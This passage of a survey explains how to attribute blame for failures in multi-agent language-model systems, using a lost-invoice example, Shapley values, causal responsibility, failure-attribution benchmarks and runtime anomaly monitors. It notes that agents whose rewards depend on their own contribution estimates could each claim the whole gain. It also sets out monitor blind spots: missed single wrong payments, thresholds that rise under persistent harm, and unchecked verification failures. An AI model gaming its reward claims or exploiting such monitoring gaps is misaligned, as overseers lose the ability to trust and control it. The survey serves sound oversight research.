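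Yang and colleagues want to train agents on these shares, but they use Shapley values only for successful runs. For failed runs, they propose finding the first error, which in the invoice run would be the Searcher's. They do not automatically count later steps as wrong, because a later agent may be trying to repair the damage. Treating success and failure differently seems right to me in principle, for the reason the invoice example shows. However, their paper is conceptual and leaves testing to future work.

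### The cost of trying every group

With $n$ agents there are $2^n$ groups, which means 8 groups for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Each group needs at least one run, and usually several, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The company also needs a test copy of its payment system, because runs on the real one could send money to the wrong account again.

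Sampling random orders reduces the computation. If an agent never makes the result worse and can add at most 1, the standard error of its estimated share after $m$ orders is at most $1/(2\sqrt{m})$. For twenty agents, 400 orders take up to 8,000 runs and give a standard error of at most 0.025. But twenty agents that share a result of 1 get only 0.05 each on average, so an error of that size could easily rank them wrongly. Reducing the limit to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders and up to 200,000 runs.

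A method that needs less computation removes one agent at a time and measures how much the result drops. It fails when agents can replace each other. If the Searcher and the Checker both work properly, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the payment needs at least one of them.

The agents could also estimate their own contributions. In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents use such estimates to negotiate rewards. In one example, an agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that another can leave a room and gain 10. The net gain is 9, the Shapley value gives each agent 4.5, and the one that escaped should therefore transfer 5.5 to the other. However, the paper's formula for estimating contributions after a task has the agent's contribution to the full group in every term, so the average equals that contribution. Under this formula,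 each agent could claim the entire 9 if neither can gain anything alone. An overseer would have another reason for caution, because the agents' own rewards depend on the estimates.

### Shapley values from a single run

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that avoids the reruns. It starts from one finished run and a scoring scheme that lists what a good output contains. For each item that earned points, a language model traces the content back through the messages to the agents that introduced it, passed it on or reworked it. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents that would have been enough for that item. If two agents are enough, a third that only reworded their material gets no credit for it.

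Suppose an invoice run goes well and the Searcher and the Checker each find the right account. The smallest sufficient groups are the Searcher with the Payer and the Checker with the Payer. Each group gets a term of 1, and all three agents together get a term of −1 so the method does not count the same success twice. Splitting each term equally among its members gives the Payer $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ and the other two $\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac16$ each. These shares match those in the table of orders, and calculating them this way requires no reruns.

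Jiang and colleagues prove that their values match the classical ones if the result depends only on which agents take part, not their order, if everything relevant is visible, and if no agent's work masks another's. Many real workflows will violate at least one of these conditions. In the invoice run, the Checker works on what the Searcher sent, so order matters, and the messages may not show what a model relied on. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the source of each piece of content can be identified. A language model makes that judgement, and they do not claim that there is a single correct answer.

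They tested the match on 50 medical questions, with three agents working on separate parts of each answer so the conditions held by design. The method's rank correlation with exact Shapley values was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time and 0.48 for asking a language model to judge the contributions. The method needed about 14 model calls per question, compared with about 96 for running all seven non-empty groups of agents.

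The method is less useful for failed runs, which matter more to an overseer. It divides points for what the output achieved, so if the only item is payment to the right account, a lost payment earns no points to divide. A company could add a negative item for paying an old account, but Jiang and colleagues found that the method sometimes reversed the direction of negative items. They also found agents that contributed little content but could bring down the whole system when attacked. The Payer could be such an agent, since it adds no information about the supplier but controls the money.

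### Causes and degrees of responsibility

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give an example where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, so under this test her throw was not a cause.

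Chockler and Halpern build on a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl that solves this by running the test under changed circumstances. It describes a situation through variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. An event $X$ is then an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- $X$ and the outcome both happened.
- There is a way of setting some of the other variables so that the outcome depends on $X$. Changing $X$ as well would prevent the outcome, and leaving $X$ alone would preserve it, even if any of the remaining variables went back to their original values.
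- $X$ contains nothing superfluous, such as Suzy sneezing while she threw.

The degree of responsibility of a cause is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that one has to change before the outcome depends on $X$. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others have to switch before one voter's choice becomes decisive, so each has degree 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

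In the invoice run, correcting either the Searcher or the Checker alone would have prevented the loss. No other change is necessary, so $k=0$ and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1. These degrees can add up to more than 1 because they are not shares of a total.

Now suppose the company replaces the Checker with a second Searcher, which uses another copy of the supplier database. Both Searchers return the old account. The Payer has instructions to prefer an account it has paid before, so it would use the old account even if only one Searcher returned it. Preventing the loss means correcting both Searchers, so for each one $k=1$ and the degree is 1/2. With ten such Searchers, it would be 1/10. A company could therefore reduce every agent's degree by adding more agents with the same fault, which would make the loss harder to prevent. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort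 law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the injury.

The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Suppose the Payer uses whichever Searcher's reply arrives first. If the model of the run contains only the two replies and the payment, both Searchers are causes of the loss. If it also includes which reply the Payer used, only the Searcher that supplied that reply is a cause. An investigator can choose between these models only if the log records what the Payer relied on, which traces tend to omit.

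A degree of responsibility of 1 doesn't imply fault either. If the investigator adds a variable for whether the Payer pays or refuses, the Payer also has degree 1, because refusing would have prevented the loss. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent had reason to think before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

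In the invoice example, suppose that one in five supplier accounts last updated in 2021 has since changed, and that one in 500 approved accounts is wrong. The Searcher had the date, so its degree of blame is about 0.2. The Payer had only an approval, so its degree of blame is about 0.002. Each agent's recorded inputs are therefore important evidence of what information it had, but they do not settle what information it should have had. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who is unaware of a drug's side effects, and who has no blame if judged by what the doctor knew but a great deal if judged by what a doctor ought to know. In the same way, the Checker never received the date, but the company may have expected it to look the date up.

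*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews another refinement, which considers what is normal. Paying an approved invoice is normal for a Payer, but approving an account without checking it is presumably not normal for a Checker. Considering normality could therefore distinguish the two agents, even though both have degree of responsibility 1. Somebody still has to specify what is normal for each agent.

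Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure covers only how critical an action was. A voter on the winning side has a degree of responsibility of 1 after both a 1–0 vote and a 100–99 vote, although many people would feel less responsible in the second case. Chockler and Halpern mention work on a version based on the Shapley value. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) compared the two approaches in a game with the same structure as the invoice example, where player 3 can bring about the outcome with either player 1 or player 2. A measure based on the smallest responsible group gives all three players 1/2 and does not account for player 3 belonging to both groups, while the Shapley value takes every group into account.

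Computing the degree of responsibility is also hard in general, and no efficient method is known for large models with many interacting variables. It may be easier for ordinary workflows. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) applies these definitions to plans that several agents carry out together, and shows that for many such plans the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A company that has written down which agent does what, and in what order, already has much of the model it would need.

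### What feature attribution cannot establish

The Shapley value also applies within a single agent. SHAP, a common method of feature attribution, treats the parts of an input as the players and the model's output as the result they share. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that an overseer cannot rely on a large family of these methods to learn, for example, whether the Checker would have refused the account if the record had been older.

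Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. Two common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

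They also assume that the feature can vary around its actual value, with some reference inputs outside that range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the actual input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

A small example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose that a Checker's approval score depends only on the age of the supplier record in years, and moves in straight lines between these points:

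| Age of record | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Score from model B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The actual record is five years old and the reference record is new. Any complete method has to give age a score of $0.9-0.9=0$ for both models. A slightly older record would lower the approval score in model A and raise it in model B, so the zero does not mean that age has no effect. Because the attribution is the same for both models, an overseer cannot use it to tell which one the company has.

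Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two behaviours an overseer might want to tell apart. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity the guaranteed chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. For any test that uses only the attribution scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 1/2 on each, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

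These guarantees are for the worst case, and the scores could be more reliable for the models that companies train. But even for a very simple class of formulas with random coefficients, the sign of the score was wrong in a quarter to a half of cases. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets and found SHAP and Integrated Gradients close to random guessing in almost all of their tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior very near the input sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images.

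Despite the theorem, all the methods work for linear models, and the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, is reliable for small enough changes. An overseer can also change the input and run the model again instead of using the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the chance of missing an effect shrinks with every query, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output never changes faster than the input, by their formula five queries are enough to detect a 1% effect from a 5% change in one feature more than 90% of the time. For ten features together, they put the number at roughly 20,000. This suggests testing the Checker by changing the date and running it again several times, which is practical for one suspected cause but not for every combination of causes.

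*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution, which scores features individually, can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score whole groups. An account number and its date might make more sense scored together than separately.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply directly to Shapley values for agents, because it requires inputs that can take more than a few values, and an agent is either in a group or out of it. The warning about zero scores still applies. The Searcher's share was zero when an absent Checker approved nothing, even though a better answer from the Searcher would have prevented the loss.

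### Explaining a model and explaining a system

Even a perfect explanation of each model might not explain what the agents do together. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses this limit for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts cause its outputs. It distinguishes a language model, which only produces probabilities for the next token, from a system, software that uses one or more models to produce something useful. Mechanistic interpretability explains the model, not the system that acts in the world.

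The gap grows when the software around the model does more, for example by calling tools or combining several answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi single out multi-agent systems, which may have properties that an analysis of the individual agents does not explain well. Their argument is philosophical and uses analogies to flocks of birds and marketplaces, not measurements. Even if they are right, the invoice system's behavior still follows from its models, software and inputs, so a full account of the agents and their connections could explain the loss, though an account of the agents alone might not.

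Suppose the Searcher's instructions were to return the latest account on file, and the Checker's were to confirm that the account matched the search result. Both followed their instructions exactly, so an investigator who examined each model separately would find no error. The loss occurred because nobody had told any agent to check whether the record was still current.

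## Experiments in which software reads the logs

An auditor can read the seven records of the invoice run in a few minutes, but other runs have more than a hundred steps, and a company may have thousands of runs a day. Researchers have therefore tested whether software, usually a language model, can read the logs instead. In most of these tests, the run has already failed, and the software has to name the agent and step responsible. In a few, the software reads the log while the agents are still working and raises an alarm.

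### Who&When and its early results

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines failure attribution as a task for software and presents Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question. People designed the other, Magentic-One, which has five specialised agents. The questions come from two public test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench, and often require agents to search the web and combine what they find.

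Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, labelling each failure with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. When an agent had browsed the web, for example, they had to visit the same pages to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those through discussion.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of presenting a log to a language model:

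- The model receives the whole log at once and names the agent and the step.
- The model receives the log one step at a time, judges whether the latest step contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- The model decides whether the mistake is in the first or the second half of the log, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

A model that reads the log step by step or in halves could make a mistake even on the invoice run. If it reads step by step, it may accept the Searcher's result because an account ending in 4417 looks plausible on its own. Splitting the log in half separates the Searcher's result from the Checker's approval, and a reader needs both to notice that the date was lost between them.

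The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. For Magentic-One, the best step accuracy was only 8.77%. The logs from the other 126 systems are short, with at most ten steps and an average of 3.6 agents (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*). On these logs, a random guess would find the right agent more than a quarter of the time and the right step at least a tenth of the time.

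OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which were strong reasoning models at the time, also performed too poorly for Zhang and colleagues to consider them usable in practice. Newer methods do much better on the same logs.

### Complete logs and re-runs

The logs in Who&When record each agent's output but not its input. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that in at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably identify the responsible step from these logs. An output-only log of the invoice run would show that the Checker approved the account, but not the Checker's instructions or the fact that it never received the date of the supplier record.

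TraceElephant, the benchmark the paper introduces, therefore records the complete input of every step, along with the agents' instructions, their tools and the system's design. It also includes the software needed to rerun each system. The benchmark has 220 failed runs, 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. A fifth of the failures do not involve several agents in the usual sense, because SWE-Agent is a single agent that writes code. The benchmark treats SWE-Agent's planning and tool-use modules as separate components.

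The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and gave it the correct answer to the task. Besides the three methods from Who&When, they tested an agent that could look up individual steps as needed, first without re-runs of the system and then with them.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Whole log | 62.2% | 28.1% |
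| Agent that looks up steps | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same agent, with re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |

When the look-up agent was not given the correct answer, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. A company investigating a lost payment usually knows which account should have received it, but it may have no correct answer to compare against if an agent wrote a misleading report or gave poor advice.

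The benefit of complete logs is clearest when parts of them are missing. These are the look-up agent's results as proportions:

| Log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without instructions and system design | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without either | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The paper's claim that full logs improve accuracy by "up to 76%" refers to the rise from 0.17 to 0.30, or 13 percentage points. That is still a large gain from information that a company can choose to keep. A company that keeps OpenTelemetry's default settings would give its software even less information than the most reduced logs in this experiment did.

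Mistakes early in a run were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, software found the mistaken step in 8% of cases when that step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, often with a poor plan or a task given to the wrong agent. An early mistake, like the Searcher's missing date, may look harmless until much later, whereas a late one often comes with an error message or an obvious contradiction.

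People also disagree about the right step. Three annotators labelled the failures, and before any discussion their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Experienced developers with the complete log therefore disagreed fairly often, and software that misses the final label may have chosen a step that one of them would have defended. It is also unclear how many runs these figures are based on, because the paper describes the annotators as dividing the runs evenly among themselves, but agreement can only be calculated for runs that at least two of them labelled.

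Software can test a suspected mistake by re-running the system. The look-up agent first proposes up to three suspected steps and, for each, what the agent at that step should have produced. The method then re-runs the system up to a suspected step, changes the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and monitors the next three steps. In the invoice example, it might tell the Searcher to include the date of the record and then monitor whether the Checker rejects the account.

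This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more correct runs out of 220. The test does not run the task to the end, because many of these systems fail anyway for reasons that no single correction removes. It can therefore show that the system behaves better for a few steps, but not that the correction would have prevented the failure. The software that proposed the hypothesis also supplies the expected result, so a misinterpretation of the task can affect both the hypothesis and the test.

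DoVer is another method that edits a suspected step and re-runs the system. This can give stronger evidence than reading the log alone, but the investigator should also repeat the run without the edit, because a language-model system that fails a task half the time will often succeed on a second attempt anyway. Even if the edited run succeeds, other steps may also have been at fault.

### Whether the Searcher or the Checker gets the blame

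Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The earlier steps stay as they were and the later ones adjust to the correction. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting the mistake at step } t \text{ makes the run succeed}\,\}$$

In the invoice run, correcting either the Searcher's or the Checker's mistake would have prevented the loss, so both mistakes are decisive. The Searcher's came first, so the Searcher is the responsible agent under Who&When's definition.

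TraceElephant's formula identifies the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* adds a rule about roles. If a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching a mistake and misses it, the rule assigns the failure to the step at which that agent misses it. In the paper's example, one agent makes up a fact, a verifier overlooks it two steps later, and the verifier is responsible. The invoice run has the same structure, so the Checker is responsible under this definition. This presumably holds even if the Payer could have refused the payment, because checking accounts is not the Payer's job.

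Software that named the Searcher would therefore count as right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant. This could account for some of the difference between its scores on the two benchmarks.

The answer also depends on how the company described each agent's job. If the Checker was told only to confirm that the account matched the search result, it was not explicitly responsible for noticing old accounts, and it would no longer be at fault under TraceElephant's rule about roles. If an annotator counts it as a mistake that the Planner never asked for a current account, the Planner is at fault under Who&When's definition, because it acted before the Searcher.

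A company that only wants to prevent the next loss can repair both agents. The definition matters more if different vendors supply the Searcher and the Checker and one of them has to pay. Under Who&When's rule, the vendor of a Checker that approves everything escapes blame whenever another agent made a correctable mistake first. Under TraceElephant's, adding a Checker is enough to shift the blame away from the Searcher's vendor. Neither rule looks like a fair basis for liability on its own, especially since both agents had a degree of responsibility of 1. The company and its vendors should agree on a definition before anything goes wrong. An attribution report should also list every step whose correction would have prevented the loss, not just the one the definition selects.

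### Newer methods

Several groups have since tried to improve on a single prompt to a language model. In October 2026, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared some of these methods with their own, SOAP. The table shows how often each method found the right step without being given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Model that reads the log | Who&When, generated systems | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
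|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| ErrorProbe | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| StepFinder | Qwen3.5-9B | 15.9% | 13.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| OAT | Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 10.1% | 15.4% | 18.8% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | 35.7% | 23.2% |
| SOAP | DeepSeek-8B | 45.5% | 28.7% | 42.6% | 30.4% |

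ErrorProbe splits the diagnosis among several language-model roles, including one that investigates and one that makes the final decision. StepFinder learns from runs in which researchers have inserted errors. OAT learns the pattern of successful runs, then searches a failed run for the step that departs most from it.

SOAP learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the responsible step. As an open language model reads each step, the method stores the model's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers $v$. Most steps in a failed run are perfectly ordinary, so the patterns that recur across all these lists mainly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP extracts these patterns as directions $u_c$ and selects a band $C$ of them. The suspicion score of a step is

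$$S = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\langle v,u_c\rangle^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The less a step has in common with the selected patterns, the higher its score.

Scoring each step separately tends to identify a step that comes after the actual mistake. The steps after a mistake may contain failed searches and repeated attempts at recovery, which look more suspicious than the mistake itself. In one of TraceElephant's runs, the final message scored highest, although it only repeated a wrong answer. An agent had made the actual mistake four steps earlier by misreading the structure of a program.

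SOAP therefore passes part of each step's suspicion back to the earlier steps that it draws on. It estimates these connections from the reading model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model uses each earlier piece of text when it processes a later one. If $B_i$ is the weighted average score of the later steps that draw on step $i$, the new score is

$$\tilde S_i = S_i+\gamma B_i$$

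where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.6, SOAP keeps only the strongest connection from each step, and both the Checker and the Payer draw mainly on the Searcher's message. With invented scores, the invoice run might look like this:

| Step | First score | Later steps that draw on it | Their average | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | Searcher | 4 | 3.4 |
| Searcher | 4 | Checker, Payer | 4 | 6.4 |
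| Checker | 3 | none | – | 3.0 |
| Payer | 5 | none | – | 5.0 |

The first scores point to the Payer and the new ones to the Searcher. But if the Payer's strongest connection is to the Checker's approval, the Checker scores 6.0 and the Searcher 5.8, so the Checker becomes the suspect. The choice between the Checker and the Searcher depends on a single attention weight, which comes from the model that reads the log. The Payer may run on a different model, so the weight is only indirect evidence of what the Payer relied on.

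Passing suspicion back helped most on the generated systems in Who&When, where it raised SOAP's accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% with the Qwen model. On the other three sets in the table, it added at most 2.3 points. Most of SOAP's advantage on those three sets comes from the first scores.

The paper's title describes the method as working "without step-level labels", which is true only of the stage where SOAP learns patterns from failed runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs, a fifth of each set, to choose the band of patterns, the value of $\gamma$ and several other settings. On TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, keeping one connection per step instead of the chosen four lowered accuracy from 23.2% to 15.9%, which is worse than passing nothing back. A company would therefore need some annotated failures of its own, or would have to use settings from other systems, which might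 not suit its agents. The test sets are also small, with only about 29 runs for Magentic-One in Who&When. Who&When Pro, a newer collection of about 12,000 failed runs, may allow firmer comparisons.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also discarded the step inputs that set TraceElephant apart, and gave SOAP only what each step produced. Even so, SOAP found the right step in 35.7–42.6% of the Captain-Agent runs, while the look-up agent in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found it in 24.7%, with complete logs but without being given the correct answer. For Magentic-One, the look-up agent's 26.4% falls between SOAP's two results. The comparison is rough because SOAP was tested on only half of the runs, but it suggests that SOAP is worth trying on complete logs.

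Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' definition of the decisive step does not quite fit TraceElephant either. They look for the step that introduced the error, so SOAP moves suspicion towards earlier steps. On a run like the invoice payment, TraceElephant's label would be the Checker, and SOAP would be marked wrong for naming the Searcher, even though the Searcher introduced the error.

Other methods with published scores include ECHO, AgenTracer, GraphTracer and FAMAS. TraceElephant reports that no runnable code was found for these four and that attempts to rebuild them did not match the published results. Until someone reproduces their scores, they deserve less weight than results that several groups have obtained.

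On one powerful graphics processor, SOAP needed 0.4 seconds for an average log from the generated systems and 0.8 seconds for one from Magentic-One. ErrorProbe took about six seconds with the same model. At these speeds, a company could have software read every failed run and give an investigator a ranked list of suspected steps. The company should not assign blame automatically from this list, because even SOAP's best result in the table is below 50%, and a score does not show what was wrong with the step. A correct diagnosis also has to lead to a repair, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* notes that existing systems largely lack a way to turn a diagnosis into changes in how their agents work together.

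### Reading the log while the agents run

Control requires the software to detect a problem early enough for someone to act. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a three-layer design for this. The agents form the bottom layer, the middle layer records their actions and rewards, and the top layer searches for harmful patterns and intervenes. It might, for example, reduce the reward of agents that hoard a shared resource.

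Alqithami tested the design only in simulation, with 10 or 50 agents drawing on a limited resource. The paper reports the agents' average reward and the inequality between them, but no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. Alqithami claims in the abstract that the interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding "in over 90% of tested configurations", but the results include no count of prevented cases. All the reported configurations used the framework, so the results can show how its settings affect the outcome, but not whether the agents would have done worse without it.

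A longer version, Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, describes the detector precisely and gives more results, again only from simulation. The detector follows a number that should stay near its normal level, such as the inequality between agents' rewards. At each step, it adds the latest reading $Z$ to a running total $S$, after subtracting the normal level $\mu$ and a small allowance $\delta$ for ordinary variation:

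$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S+Z-\mu-\delta)$$

If the total exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and starts again from zero. Suppose the company normally makes two payments an hour to accounts that nobody has confirmed for years. With an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 6, the detector subtracts 3 from each reading:

| Hour | Payments to old accounts | Reading minus 3 | Running total |
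|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 7, alarm |

The number of such payments rises in hour 3, and the alarm goes off in hour 5. This method is good for detecting a gradual change that no single reading would show. It would miss a single wrong payment, which would raise the reading from 2 to 3 and leave the total at zero.

The detector also adjusts its threshold to stay within a false-alarm budget. The threshold rises after an alarm and falls slightly after each step without one, until the share of steps with an alarm matches the budget. But the adjustment counts genuine alarms as well as false ones. If a harmful pattern persists, the threshold keeps rising and genuine alarms become rarer. In a system with no problems, the threshold falls until some alarms occur. The adjustments get smaller over time, which slows both effects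 but does not remove them.

When Alqithami introduced misbehaving agents, the median delay before detection was 71 steps, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 39 to 177 steps. The invoice run lasts only four steps, so it would end long before the median delay had passed. The total alarm budget is 0.05 per step. If the detector used the whole budget on a system without violations, it would raise three or four false alarms in 71 steps, so the delay reveals little about the detector's usefulness without the number of false alarms.

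After an alarm, the framework ranks the agents by responsibility. It draws an arrow between two events if the earlier one helps predict the later one. It then counts the paths from each agent's actions to the harmful event, weighting a path with $k$ arrows by $0.8^k$. If the invoice run forms a simple chain from the Planner to the loss, the Payer gets 34% of the responsibility, the Checker 27%, the Searcher 22% and the Planner 17%. The agent closest to the loss always gets the largest share in such a chain, so the ranking would put the Payer first, although it made no mistake, and the Searcher only third.

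Despite this, the top-ranked agent was the right one in 97% of cases when a tenth of the agents were misbehaving. This result is not comparable with the 65.9% from TraceElephant. The simulated attackers could misbehave repeatedly, and the framework adds up scores over a window of 25 steps, so it can recognise an agent that keeps misbehaving. In TraceElephant, the task is to identify the agent that caused one particular failure, and that agent may have behaved well at every other step.

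Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations under 324 combinations of conditions. In 96% of the combinations, the framework reduced the share of compromised interactions compared with agents trained by a standard method, and total reward hardly changed. The median relative reduction was 11.9%, so a share of 20% would fall to about 17.6%. Alqithami also proves that the share stays below 100% in the long run if interventions impose a loss greater than an attacker's gain, but this guarantee is weak because it would allow a share of 99%.

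Two features make the design hard to transfer to the invoice system. First, to save bandwidth, the log stores hashes of what each agent observed and did instead of the content, so an investigator could see when the Checker acted but not which account it approved. Second, the mildest intervention reduces an agent's reward, which only influences agents that are still learning from rewards. A language-model agent normally does not learn this way while it pays invoices, so the company would have to withdraw the agent's access to a tool or hold the payment instead.

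In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) built a failure detector for language-model agents and tested it on seven applications running on two common platforms. The failures included made-up facts, biased answers, hidden instructions from attackers and corrupted memory. The experiment used working agents rather than a mathematical simulation, but the applications were test systems, and two were designed to show particular failures.

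LumiMAS uses small neural networks called autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. After training on ordinary logs, they reconstruct ordinary runs well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. One network receives figures such as how long each agent worked and the number of tokens and tool calls. A second receives a numerical representation of the text the agents wrote, and a third combines the two. Solomon and colleagues chose small networks because having a language model read every step would add delay and cost.

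Language models run only after an alarm. One categorises the problem and can also label the run harmless, which filters out some false alarms. Another reads the log in order and names the first agent to introduce the unusual behaviour. In the invoice example, that would be the Searcher, as it would be under Who&When's definition.

But LumiMAS might never get that far. A run in which the Searcher returns an account, the Checker approves it and the Payer pays looks like hundreds of correct runs. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not explicitly cover incomplete or incorrect verification, and that such failures may show up only indirectly, for example in an unusual number of tokens. The Checker's approval was a failure of this kind. LumiMAS should be better suited to detecting an attack that makes an agent repeat itself or abandon its task.

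The false-alarm rate would also determine whether a company could let such a detector hold payments. Suppose the agents pay 10,000 invoices a day, and ten payments would go to a wrong account. A detector that catches nine of them and raises a false alarm for 1% of the rest would hold about 109 payments, of which about 100 are correct. People could probably review that many in a day, but at a false-alarm rate of 10% they would have about 1,000 correct payments to review. The alarm also has to come between the Checker's approval and the transfer, which may be only a second or two apart. For a single payment, a fixed rule that refuses any account without a recent date would be simpler and more reliable than a detector of unusual behaviour.

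## Experiments with feature attribution and counterfactual explanation

When software names the Checker's approval as the faulty step, an overseer still does not know what led the Checker to approve. The overseer can use feature attribution to look for the cause in the agent's input, or counterfactual explanation to learn what would have happened if an input or an action had been different. Counterfactual explanation often involves running the system again.

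### How LIME and SHAP score an output

LIME, like SHAP, is a common method of feature attribution. Suppose the Checker's input consists of the supplier's name and the Searcher's message, and its model gives these probabilities of approval when one or both are missing:

| Input | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| Name and message | 0.9 |
| Message only | 0.5 |
| Name only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

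SHAP scores each part by its Shapley value, which is the average of what the part adds over every order in which the parts can be added. The message adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if the name is already there, so its score is 0.55. The name adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if the message is already there, so its score is 0.25. The two scores sum to 0.8, the full difference between 0.1 and 0.9.

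LIME fits a simple model, a weighted sum, around one case. It creates variants of the input, records the output for each, and finds the weights that best fit these outputs, with more emphasis on variants close to the original. If it leaves out the empty input as too different from the original, the message scores 0.7 and the name 0.4. Both methods rank the message first, but the size of the scores depends on which variants count. Real inputs have far more than two parts, so both methods usually work from a sample of variants.

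### Treating another agent's message as a feature

In this example, one of the features is a message from another agent. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust, risk and security in multi-agent systems, suggests applying LIME and SHAP to groups of agents in this way. An overseer could then use the scores to see which agent's message most influenced a decision. The review also suggests removing or changing one agent's contribution and observing how the joint result changes.

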